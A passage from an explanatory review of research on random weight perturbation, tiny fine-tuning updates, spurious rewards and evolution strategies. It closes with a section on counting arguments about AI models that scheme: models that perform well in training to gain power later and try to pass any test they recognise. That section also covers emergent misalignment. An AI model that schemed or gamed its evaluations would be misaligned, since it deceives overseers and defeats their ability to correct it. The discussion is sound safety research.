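| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 38.0 | 48.3 | 52.5 | 49.8 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 64.3 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 74.4 |
| ROCStories (putting sentences in order) | 65.2 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 65.3 |
| USPTO (classifying chemical reactions) | 28.6 | 42.6 | 42.7 | 36.3 |

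Dufour and colleagues also gave both weight noise and the output bias 5,000 draws, using Gan and Isola's original setup. They found no significant difference for 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each method was ahead in three of the other six. The output bias's large advantage on MATH-500 therefore doesn't extend to more draws or to tasks in general, but the output bias does match weight noise without changing the weights.

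The results in the sampling column count just as much against the idea that the gains come from specialist networks. Gan and Isola reported 66.8% for a vote of this kind on Countdown with the same model, far below RandOpt's 85.0%. Dufour and colleagues got 92.1%, which suggests that the earlier baseline was much too weak.

Selection matters more for weaker models. With Qwen2.5 1.5B on Countdown, the sampling vote scored 24.9%, weight noise 33.2% and the output bias 40.4%. A fixed bias acts the same way on every question, so one that helps on the 200 selection examples can also help on new ones. Ordinary sampling draws new random numbers each time, so it has no fixed bias to select.

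Selection doesn't always find a skill, either. On the chemistry task, both kinds of noise brought all three Qwen models to exactly 31.9%, the score for always naming the most common reaction type. Two of these models had started at 6% to 7%, so a network that gives the same answer to every question would count as a large improvement under the definition of δ(m).

In Dufour and colleagues' weight-noise search on Countdown, the best individual network gained 11 points on the selection examples but only 2.4 on new questions. On 200 new questions, a sample of the selected networks averaged 69.7%, compared with 69.4% for unselected noisy networks. Much of the twelve-bit budget apparently went into fitting the selection examples.

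These results undermine the argument that RandOpt works because it finds expert networks, since varied answers, selection and voting can produce the same gains without changing the weights. They don't refute the density measurements, which come from scoring networks one at a time, without a vote. Dufour and colleagues say that useful structure may still exist near pretrained weights, and that larger models may show effects that an output bias can't reproduce. Their language experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters.

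Their explanation of why the two kinds of noise act alike also holds only for small changes. If the noise is weak enough, its effect on the token scores is nearly proportional to its size. At σ = 0.001, this approximation correctly predicted 89.7% of the cases where noise changed the model's top-scoring token. The figure fell to 47.2% at σ = 0.004 and 25.3% at σ = 0.006. Gan and Isola measured density at σ = 0.005, where the noise may change the computation in ways the approximation misses.

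### Wide and narrow regions

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, offer an explanation that involves the model's internal states. They found that adding one fixed vector to each layer's activations, the same for every input, is often enough to adapt a model to a task. Each such set of vectors lies in a region of similar sets that also work. The wider this region is, the more likely random weight noise should be to find an expert by chance.

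To test this, they made 300 copies of each of 18 models, adding random noise to the weights at several levels. They kept the 20 copies that did best on 32 selection examples and retested them on 64 new ones. A copy counted as an expert if it still beat the original by at least 10 percentage points and wrote fluently.

On GSM8K they found experts in 12 of the 18 models, and on average 20% of the retested copies qualified. The share was 87% for Qwen2.5 3B but 12% for the much larger Qwen3.6 27B, so size alone doesn't predict how common experts are. Four of the 12 models had shares of 3% or less, which could be due to chance because the test had only 64 questions.

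The result for Qwen2.5 3B looks hard to reconcile with that of Zhang and colleagues, whose best of 5,000 copies of the same model gained only 1.6 points on GSM8K. The gap may again come from answer formats. A model that starts with a low score because the checker rejects its answer format has far more room to improve.

Gröger and colleagues also searched for nine other behaviors, such as answering in bullet points, copying the input or applying a simple cipher. They measured the width of each region by scaling and rotating the trained vectors and recording how often at least half of the effect remained. The search found experts for 17% of the model-behavior pairs in the quarter with the widest regions and for none in the quarter with the narrowest. No model had an expert for any of the three behaviors with the narrowest regions, which were answering in French, as a pirate and as a grumpy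 critic.

Many language models will answer in French when asked. So an ability can be easy to bring out with a prompt but too rare near the pretrained weights to appear in 300 random draws.

The evidence for this explanation is a moderate correlation of 0.43 among the eight models that had any experts for these behaviors. The widths also describe changes to activations, while the search changes weights. A comparison on GSM8K provides some further support. When an expert solved a problem that the original model didn't, the trained vectors also solved it 1.36 times as often as chance would predict.

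### Searching for one strong network

If good networks are common near a pretrained model, a smarter search should be able to find one that works without a vote. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, tried this with Bayesian optimization, a method designed for problems where each test takes a lot of time or compute. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far, uses it to predict the scores of untested candidates, and next tests one whose predicted score is high or uncertain. To keep the search manageable, they considered only combinations of 64 random directions in weight space.

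With 200 tests, the best network from this search did about as well as RandOpt's best single network from 1,000 draws, or slightly better. The clearest gain was for Qwen2.5 0.5B on Countdown, where it scored 9.3% compared with 6.8%. Most other differences were smaller than the variation between runs. On MATH-500, the selected networks scored below the original model, although they had beaten it on the examples used to select them.

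A stronger search can also overfit more. In one GSM8K run, Cendra and colleagues ranked all 200 candidates by their score on the selection examples. Test accuracy stayed around 68% as the selection score rose from about 80% to the best candidate's 88%. Using 1,000 selection examples instead of 200 raised both the best and the worst results.

One of the ten runs with Qwen2.5 3B on Countdown found a much better network. It scored 34.5% on new questions, compared with 21.3% for the next best run and 15.5% for the original model. Later runs never found that region again, even when they searched the same 64 directions. RandOpt didn't find a network this good in five runs of 1,000 draws each, which puts the density of such networks near the original model below about 0.06%.

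Lžičař, in *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, also distinguishes how common useful changes are from how easy they are to find. Lžičař used Qwen2.5 7B on Countdown and tried to learn a few useful directions within a space of eight random changes. On four sets of problems, searches restricted to fewer directions beat the unrestricted search twice and lost twice. The restricted searches looked better when Lžičař picked the winner by its test score, which isn't possible in practice.

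Zhang and colleagues had more success by combining many draws into one network. Their method, CoRP, works as follows:

1. Score 500 noisy copies, keep the best ones and average their changes, with more weight on higher scores.
2. Repeat the average with extra weight on changes that point in a similar direction to the first one.
3. Apply the result to the original model only if it helps on examples that played no part in steps 1 and 2.
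4. Draw new changes around the improved model and repeat until a change fails this check.

Combining random changes uses far more of the information in their scores than keeping only the best one. If the score depended linearly on the weights, the best of 500 changes would move the model about 3 standard deviations in the useful direction. To combine them instead, one can multiply each change by its score minus the average score, add the results, and scale the sum to the length of a single change. The combined change would move the model about √500 ≈ 22 standard deviations in that direction. Evolution strategies build on the same principle.

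Across the 25 combinations of model and task, CoRP improved the original model by 8.1 points on average, a little over half of RandOpt's gain with 50 votes. With Llama on Countdown, it produced a single network that scored 42.3%, about four times the score of the best of RandOpt's 5,000 draws.

Zhang and colleagues also found evidence that good changes have something in common. They repeatedly split the 50 best changes into two random halves and compared the main directions of variation in each half. These directions overlapped more than expected by chance in all 25 cases, although the average directions of the two halves agreed in only 10. Dufour and colleagues found that pairs of selected changes were no more alike than random pairs, but comparing pairs can easily miss shared structure in a space with billions of dimensions.

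## How small an update adapts a pretrained model

Random search around a pretrained model samples changes in billions of dimensions. Gradient-based training can adapt the model by setting far fewer values, and the number needed roughly indicates how much a task requires beyond what the model already has.

### Intrinsic dimension

In 2018 Chunyuan Li and colleagues trained networks inside small random slices of parameter space. They froze the starting weights θ₀, drew a fixed random matrix P, and trained only a short list v of d numbers:

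θ = θ₀ + Pv.

Each number in v moves all the weights at once, in its own random direction. The task's intrinsic dimension is the smallest d at which training reaches 90% of normal performance. For an MNIST classifier with 199,210 parameters, it was about 750.

A random slice contains a good setting only if the good settings extend in nearly all directions. In ordinary space, a random line can easily hit a large sheet but will almost always miss a thin wire. Good settings can still be rare even then. For example, if each of the 750 numbers had to land in the right 1% of its range, a random draw would succeed once in 10^1,500 tries.

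Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues applied the method to pretrained language models in 2020. By training only 200 numbers, they brought the RoBERTa model to 90% of its fully fine-tuned performance at recognizing paraphrases. Intrinsic dimension was lower in larger models and fell as pretraining continued.

### Thirteen parameters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the most popular way to train a small update. It freezes each weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

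W′ = W + AB.

A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, A has eight columns and B has eight rows, so training sets only 65,536 numbers for that matrix. Across an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, LoRA trains about 3 million parameters even at rank 1, according to *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026).

Their method, TinyLoRA, trains far fewer parameters. It splits each weight matrix into components ordered by strength and changes only how the two strongest combine. Fixed random matrices turn a short list of trained numbers into this change, and many weight matrices can share the same list.

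Training 13 parameters on GSM8K with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 parameters raised it to 95%. At 16 bits each, 13 parameters hold 208 bits. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to the same question, then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

The apparent gain depends heavily on the untrained model's score. In a second experiment, which used harder training problems, the same untrained model's GSM8K score is listed as 88.2%, and training 13 parameters added less than four points. The averages over six math benchmarks are more convincing. The untrained model averaged 40.3%, compared with 50.1% after training 13 parameters, 53.2% after training 196, and 55.2% after training all 7.6 billion. Training 13 parameters therefore produced about two-thirds of the full gain.

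Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate written solutions, reached only 83% on GSM8K with 13 trained parameters. Morris and colleagues suspect that imitation uses the small capacity on irrelevant details, because the model is trained to reproduce every word of the solution. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per answer, but that information is relevant to the task.

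The researchers suggest that so few numbers can be enough because the knowledge is already in the model and only the style has to change, for instance toward longer answers. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and tiny updates helped only larger models. All the tests were in mathematics.

### One example, or random rewards

A small update can still require sampling many answers. The GSM8K run sampled four answers to each of 7,500 problems on each of three passes, or 90,000 answers in total. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used only one problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, but sampled 1,024 answers to it at every step.

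Training on a single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500, matching the score from training on 1,209 problems. Training on any one of many other problems raised the score by about 30 points or more. One of these problems asks for a wind speed and ends with taking the cube root of 2,048. The model could nearly solve it before training, giving the correct value of 12.7 in 57.8% of samples and 12.8, the slightly wrong answer that earned the reward, in 6.3%. It learned to give the rewarded answer within 100 steps, but its scores on other problems kept improving for more than 1,000 steps after that.

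Training on one problem about wind raised a model's scores in algebra, geometry and number theory, which it could not have learned from that problem. Wang and colleagues found that fixing the answer format accounted for much of the gain from some examples and a similar share of the gain from the full training set. When they trained with no reward, using only a term that encourages varied output, the score on MATH-500 rose by 27.4 points.

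Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, rewarded Qwen2.5-Math 7B for the wrong things. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

These results depend on the model family. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models gained little from the coin-flip reward or got worse. Even the Qwen model gained at most 4.5 points from such rewards on AIME 2025, a competition held after its training data ended.

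Part of the difference comes from the Qwen model's habit of often working through problems by writing Python code, although it can't run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, even with random rewards. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, using code on every question would have added 11.5 points, so the increase in code use accounts for at most about half of the coin-flip gain.

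In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far a token's probability can move in one update, typically to within 20% of its old value. Without clipping, random rewards should push a model in no particular direction on average. A token with a probability of 90% cannot reach the upper limit, which would be 108%, but a token at 1% reaches it at 1.2%. Clipping therefore blocks more of the random increases in rare tokens' probabilities, which favors what the model already tends to do.

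Other researchers dispute this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, cites a calculation that the clipping effect is too small to matter. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue instead that random rewards do less damage to models that already get most answers right.

Memorization is another possible cause. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math 7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that much of the apparent gain also disappears if the untrained model gets the questions without a chat template, the markers that normally surround a user's message. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of several such papers. They argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a prompt with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

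Memorization can't be the whole explanation, because random rewards produced gains on newly generated arithmetic problems in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on identical answers with identical random rewards. The checkpoint from the end of pretraining gained an average of 0.6 points over 16 runs. The other checkpoint was taken slightly later, after training had moved to more carefully chosen data. It gained an average of 4.5 points, and its best run went from 13.5% to 80%.

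The 80% figure depends on picking the best of 16 runs, which takes four bits of selection and requires knowing the right answers. Random rewards here work partly like random noise in the weights, because they produce varied models from which someone picks a good one. But the same procedure did almost nothing for the earlier checkpoint, so what the model had already learned mattered more than the reward.

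### One constant vector per layer

Gröger and colleagues' shift adapter adds one fixed vector to a model's activations at each layer. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it has about 40,000 trained parameters, compared with 9.2 million for a rank-8 LoRA.

Across 17 tasks and 18 models, mean accuracy was 0.620 without adaptation, 0.746 with the shift adapter, and 0.745 with rank-8 LoRA. Full fine-tuning reached only 0.718, which suggests that the training setup didn't suit it.

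Gröger and colleagues also replaced each trained LoRA's output with a constant, the average of what it added to the activations over many inputs. This kept 85% of the gain on the 17 tasks. Removing the average and keeping only the part that varies between inputs kept 61%, so either part alone can produce most of the gain.

Two other tests used rules the model could not have learned in pretraining: a letter cipher with an arbitrary key and an arbitrary lookup table of words. In these tests, the constant average kept only 74% of LoRA's gain, compared with 92% on simple operations the model already knew, such as copying the input.

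A shift adapter trained directly on the cipher or the table, however, did as well as LoRA. A constant vector can thus store new information that the model then applies. Specifying a substitution for all 26 letters takes only 88 bits, and 40,000 numbers can store far more. The success of a small, constant update therefore does not prove that the model already contained the answer.

The adapter's success at different stages of pretraining is better evidence that the base model contributes most of the ability. After OLMo 2 7B had trained on 9 billion tokens, a shift raised its accuracy at classifying texts from 0.57 to 0.86. On science and expert questions, neither a shift nor LoRA did better than always giving the most common answer until the model had trained on more than 105 billion tokens. The update was equally small throughout, so its later success on these questions depended on the additional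 pretraining.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies train a model without calculating any gradients. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied them to all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters:

1. Make 30 copies of the current model, the parent, and add different random noise to the weights of each.
2. Score every copy on the training problems.
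3. Subtract the average score from each copy's score and divide by the standard deviation.
4. Multiply each copy's noise by its adjusted score, average the results, and move the parent a small step in that direction. Then start again.

Earlier work used populations of 10,000 or more on much smaller networks. The table shows percent accuracy on Countdown, using the better of two GRPO settings.

| Model | Untrained | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
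|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

PPO and GRPO did far better with Llama in Qiu and colleagues' experiments than in Gan and Isola's comparison with RandOpt, where both ended at about 10%. Qiu and colleagues tuned the settings for each method and model, and found that both methods made little progress with the wrong settings.

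Evolution strategies can keep improving the parent even when almost none of the 30 copies are better than it. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, tested this with Qwen2.5 7B on Countdown and small Sudokus. At first, many copies beat the parent. Partway through training that share fell to about zero, but the parent kept improving. The same happened with OLMo 2 7B and with a small image classifier that started from random weights.

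The noise added to each copy of the model affects its score in two ways. It moves the copy slightly up or down the slope of the score, depending on the direction of the noise. It also does general damage, which is nearly the same for every copy because random vectors in billions of dimensions all have almost exactly the same length. Subtracting the average score in step 3 removes this shared damage and leaves the differences due to the slope.

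Suppose the parent scores 70%, general damage from the noise lowers every copy's score by 5 points, and movement along the slope adds or subtracts about 1 point. The copies then score around 65%, and only one in 3.5 million beats the parent. With Dailey and colleagues' settings, the averaged step is about an eleventh as long as the noise in a single copy. General damage grows with the square of the length, so it falls from 5 points to 0.04. The step still moves the parent half as far up the slope as a typical copy's noise does, which adds half a point. The parent therefore gains about 0.46 points, even though all 30 copies scored below it.

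Measurements support this account. Dailey and colleagues scored the same random changes at several sizes, and those that did relatively well at a large, harmful size usually did relatively well at a small one too. When the changes were much smaller, some of the changed models did outperform the original, but training was slower because tiny irregularities in the score obscured its slope.

The density of better neighbors doesn't limit how far training can improve a model. At the noise level used for training, that density was close to zero while the score continued to rise. Evolution strategies can use differences in score between copies that are all worse than the current model, whereas RandOpt works only if some of the copies it samples are better.

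Thirty copies per step are enough only because the model is pretrained. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from scratch with evolution strategies and found they needed very large populations, the largest of which had 1,048,576 copies per step.

### Elicitation or new ability

If updating 13 numbers or rewarding answers at random can improve a model's mathematics, post-training may only bring out abilities that pretraining created. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

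Models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, they found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

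Training can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it solves in many attempts. Suppose training raises the success rate on nine problems from 10% to 80%, and lowers it on a tenth problem from 2% to zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from about 9% to 72%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves all ten, while the trained model solves only nine.

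Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones, whereas training on a stronger model's answers can add them. Other researchers responded by training for longer and by designing tasks that distinguish strengthening existing solutions from adding new ones. ProRL (2025) reported that prolonged reinforcement learning solved some problems that the base model failed on every attempt. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on models partway through pretraining raised the success rate both with one attempt per problem and with 32.

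In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) ran the cleanest test by controlling everything the model had seen. They pretrained a small transformer to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time, then rewarded it only for reaching the right final letter. Solving the harder problems one rule at a time would have exceeded the model's output limit, so the model needed shortcuts that combined rules. For example, if the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", a valid shortcut turns "bae" directly into "a".

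The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts, mostly with shortcuts that had never appeared as steps in its pretraining data. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3 4B to simplify logic circuits.

Even this doesn't prove that the solutions were absent before. A run of 1,024 failures on one problem rules out only success rates above about 0.3% per attempt. The shortcuts were also combinations of rules the model had already learned. Still, raising a success rate from one in a million to one in two takes 19 bits of selection, and for anyone using the model, that is a new ability. The dispute is partly about how high a success rate must be to count as an ability.

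In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that what reinforcement learning can add depends on the base model. If the model sometimes produces full solutions, reinforcement learning makes them more common. If it knows the individual steps but rarely combines them, reinforcement learning can teach the combination, as long as the model succeeds at least occasionally during training. If it lacks the steps themselves, it needs other training first. In experiments with three small models, some checkpoints that had mastered every step still learned nothing because they never produced a complete solution to reward. A modest number of worked examples that combined the steps was enough to get learning started.

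Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute when successes are rare, even if the final change to the model is small. At a success rate of one in 100,000, only about one in 12,500 groups of eight answers contains anything to reward. Frontier companies publish little about how much compute they use for post-training. When xAI presented Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. In December 2025, DeepSeek put the post-training budget of its V3.2 model at more than 10% of the pretraining cost. Neither figure covers the current models of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

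## Counting arguments about misaligned goals

Models with very different goals can behave identically in training. One might perform well because it has the goal its developers intended, and another because performing well helps it achieve a different goal later. Some arguments about AI risk therefore depend on what share of well-performing models have the wrong goal.

### The strict and hazy versions

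In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, a limited stretch of activity. Without scheming, the model needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward. It could want the coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could have almost any goal that extends beyond the episode, such as maximizing the number of paperclips, staples or happy people over all time. Any of these goals gives it a reason to behave well in training if doing so helps it gain power.

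According to the strict counting argument, training will probably produce a schemer, because schemers outnumber non-schemers among the possible high-reward models. This assumes that training is about equally likely to produce any of the models counted. Carlsmith doubts that assumption. Training may favor some models over others, just as a person who prefers Mexican food may choose a Mexican restaurant in a town with ten times as many Chinese ones.

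Carlsmith gives more weight to a hazy version of the counting argument. In this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so scheming deserves substantial probability unless there is a good reason why training would avoid it. Carlsmith admits that this reasoning is unprincipled. He puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans, understands its own situation, and has had standard training on varied, long tasks.

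Training that selects against schemers might overcome even a huge majority of schemer-like goals. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, a ratio that 100 bits of selection would offset. If each step of gradient descent halved the remaining possibilities, 100 extra steps would be enough, and a large training run may have more than a million. But training can only select against schemers if they perform worse in it. Carlsmith thinks they might, because a schemer has to work out why it should behave well and keep checking whether to stop.

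### The overfitting objection

Belrose and Pope (2024) argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks always overfit, since a network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do anything on new inputs.

Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. Of all the functions that fit the training problems, about one in 10^(185 million) also gets more than half of the remaining problems right, yet real networks do generalize.

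Networks can also represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found examples by rewarding a classifier for mistakes on data outside the training set. These networks fit the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new data. Chance is 50%, and ordinary training reached 98.5%.

Belrose and Pope argue that counting arguments fail because they rely on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favor one. The resulting probabilities depend on how the possibilities are divided up. Belrose and Pope think the hazy version of the argument makes the same mistake, and they put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Carlsmith's 25% isn't directly comparable, because it assumes a goal-directed model that understands its situation.

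*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if the chord's two endpoints are random points on the circle, 1/2 if the chord crosses a random radius at a right angle at a random point, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point in the circle.

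### One unit, three measures

The choice of measure matters just as much for the threshold unit from the first section. Suppose the unit decides whether an assistant should take an action, based on whether the user asked for it (x₁) and whether it is authorized (x₂). In training, the assistant should act when both are true and not when both are false. Training never covers the mixed cases, so four rules fit the training data.

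| Rule | Functions counted equally | Weighted by parameter volume | Reached by long gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act if both are true (AND) | 25% | 14.4% | 0% |
| Act if either is true (OR) | 25% | 14.4% | 0% |
| Act if the user asked (x₁) | 25% | 35.6% | 50% |
| Act if authorized (x₂) | 25% | 35.6% | 50% |

The second column uses Gaussian draws, as before. For the third, each run starts from such a draw and descends the smooth loss in small steps. The two inputs are equal in both training examples, so every step changes w₁ and w₂ by the same amount and their difference stays fixed. The bias b shrinks toward zero because the two examples pull it in opposite directions and the one with the smaller margin pulls harder. The unit's total is w₁ − w₂ + b when the user asked but the action isn't authorized, and w₂ − w₁ + b in the opposite case. Once b is smaller in size than the difference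 between the weights, the unit copies whichever input started with the larger weight.

If the developers intended AND, the probability of getting the intended rule falls from 25% to 14.4% to 0% across the columns. If they intended "act if authorized", it rises from 25% to 35.6% to 50%. A more realistic measure can therefore make the intended rule more or less likely.

The result also depends on when training stops. If training stopped as soon as the network fit both labels, the 4.4% of runs that start at AND would stay there. When Mingard and colleagues estimated how often SGD reaches each function, they similarly ended most runs at the first pass through the data with perfect training accuracy.

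### Counting programs instead of functions

In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued that they were counting the wrong things. He would count programs, written as random strings of bits. A program for addition is short, and the bits after it can take any value without changing what it does. A program that memorizes examples needs many more specific bits, so far fewer strings contain it. Counting this way gives shorter programs more weight, as in the coding theorem, and this weighting implies that networks will generalize.

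The same count can favor scheming. Suppose that, given everything else the model knows, the aligned goal takes 30 bits to specify. A particular long-term goal takes 60 bits, of which 20 make the goal long-term and 40 say what it is. The aligned goal is then about a billion times as likely as that particular goal. But if every choice of the other 40 bits also leads to scheming, the long-term goals together have a probability of 2^(−20), which is 1,024 times that of the aligned goal. If making a goal long-term took 40 bits instead of 20, the aligned goal would be 1,024 times as likely as all of them together. Nobody has measured how many bits a neural network needs to specify the aligned goal or to make a goal long-term.

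Another commenter pointed out that this comparison leaves out the possibility that a model is neither aligned nor a schemer but pursues something that closely tracks reward. There may be many such goals, and the comparison would need to count them too.

Belrose answered that neural networks are nothing like this idealized computer, and that if anyone did want to count, the correct measure would be the distribution from which the network's initial parameters are drawn. Hubinger was also willing to count over parameters, but thought nobody understood parameter space well enough. The two sides therefore nearly agreed that the relevant quantity is density under the initialization distribution, but neither had an estimate of it.

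### Whether simplicity favors schemers

Networks avoid overfitting at least partly because of simplicity bias, but the two sides disagree about whether a schemer is simple. Belrose and Pope say that scheming requires a model to change its behavior drastically in response to subtle signs that it could escape, whereas networks favor functions whose outputs change little as the inputs change. Carlsmith replies that a schemer pursues the same goal before and after that change, so he is judging the simplicity of the goal rather than of the behavior. Experiments on random networks have measured only the simplicity of input-output functions.

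Carlsmith also expects the advantage of a simpler goal to be tiny. A model with 2^50 concepts can give each one a 50-bit label, so pointing to the intended goal instead of a simpler one might take about 50 extra parameters out of a trillion. The reasoning behind scheming could use a much larger share of the model's resources, such as 0.1% of its computation if it took ten of the 10,000 sequential steps available for each input. These figures are made up for illustration. Carlsmith thinks the extra computation probably outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal, but calls this mostly an intuitive judgment.

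### Newer versions of the argument

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states its assumptions more openly than earlier work. It defines a randomly generated goal as a random utility function, which gives every possible outcome a value from 0 to 1. The probability distribution over these functions must be symmetric, meaning that swapping any outcomes leaves it unchanged. A world where people flourish is therefore no more likely to get a high value than any other outcome. Training on human text and human feedback is unlikely to have this symmetry, so a result about random goals doesn't automatically apply to a trained model.

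*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) treats counting as one of several considerations. In its simplified picture of training, three kinds of motivation can earn the highest reward: seeking reward or influence directly, scheming, and a patchwork of narrower motives that together cover every training task. Counting favors schemers over reward-seekers because many long-term goals lead to scheming, but speed favors reward-seekers because they can skip reasoning about long-term plans. Pretraining may favor the intended motives if it makes them familiar to the model, although those motives earn less than the maximum when the reward is flawed.

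The choice of measure is still in dispute. In a discussion of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, one commenter argued that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of possible goals under almost any measure, unless someone built very specific information into the measure. The essay's author replied that very few of the possible DNA sequences for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution made legs common. Nobody knows, the author argued, how hard it is to design a training process that does the same for friendliness. The commenter partly agreed, saying that the main task is to figure out how training changes the initial odds.

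### What experiments have measured

The closest thing to a volume measurement for goals comes from a small grid world. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained networks to move a mouse to a piece of cheese. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of the episodes and in a random position in the rest. A network typically first learned to move up or left at random. It then learned to head for the corner, picking up the cheese if it was on the way, and finally to go straight to the cheese.

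The researchers estimated λ, the local learning coefficient, for 25 networks at each stage. The averages were 28, 126 and 329, so corner-seeking was simpler than cheese-seeking by this volume-based measure.

Elliott and colleagues also proved how an idealized Bayesian learner trades simplicity against reward. It prefers the simpler of two policies as long as

difference in λ > (n / ln n) × difference in average reward,

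where n is the number of episodes and n is large. If corner-seeking earned 0.05 less reward per episode, for example, the learner would prefer it for the first 43,000 episodes or so. The sequence of stages fits this picture, but nobody has established how closely SGD follows such a learner.

Elliott and colleagues suggest that seeking resources could likewise be simpler than learning a separate strategy for every environment, but they didn't test this. The training data can change which solution a network learns. *Patterning* (2026) describes choosing training examples to steer a network towards one of two algorithms for checking parentheses.

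In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples from one narrow domain makes it harmful in many others. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) reports that models can learn to be harmful only in the trained domain, but that general harmfulness is a more stable and efficient solution. According to *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a post on this work, the general solution had a lower training loss even after accounting for the size of the update, and it was more robust to changes in the weights. When the researchers removed the penalty that had kept a model's harmfulness narrow and continued training, the model became generally harmful.

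In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for better-behaved solutions. They found no strong examples with better overall alignment at a similar or lower training loss. These results suggest that a broad disposition can be easier to learn than a narrow one, even if the data only require the narrow one.

But the effect can depend on superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few harmless examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, largely because the responses differed in length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. All these experiments also involve openly harmful answers, which training on good behavior can penalize directly, whereas a schemer would give good answers in training.

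### Why nobody has measured the volume of a goal

To measure the volume of parameter space that a goal occupies, researchers would have to draw parameter settings, keep those that perform well in training, and sort them by goal. Random draws from the initialization distribution would practically never yield a language model capable enough to keep. Sampling near a pretrained model produces plenty of working networks, but it covers only the region around a model that training has already selected.

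Sorting the networks is a separate problem. The grid world has only 14,520 states, so Elliott and colleagues could check what a network did in every one. Nobody can check every input to a language model, and a schemer would try to pass any test it recognized. Scherlis and Belrose avoided the problem by measuring similarity of output on 20 texts. A region defined this way can include models with different goals that give similar outputs on those texts, and leave out models that have the same goal but word their answers differently.

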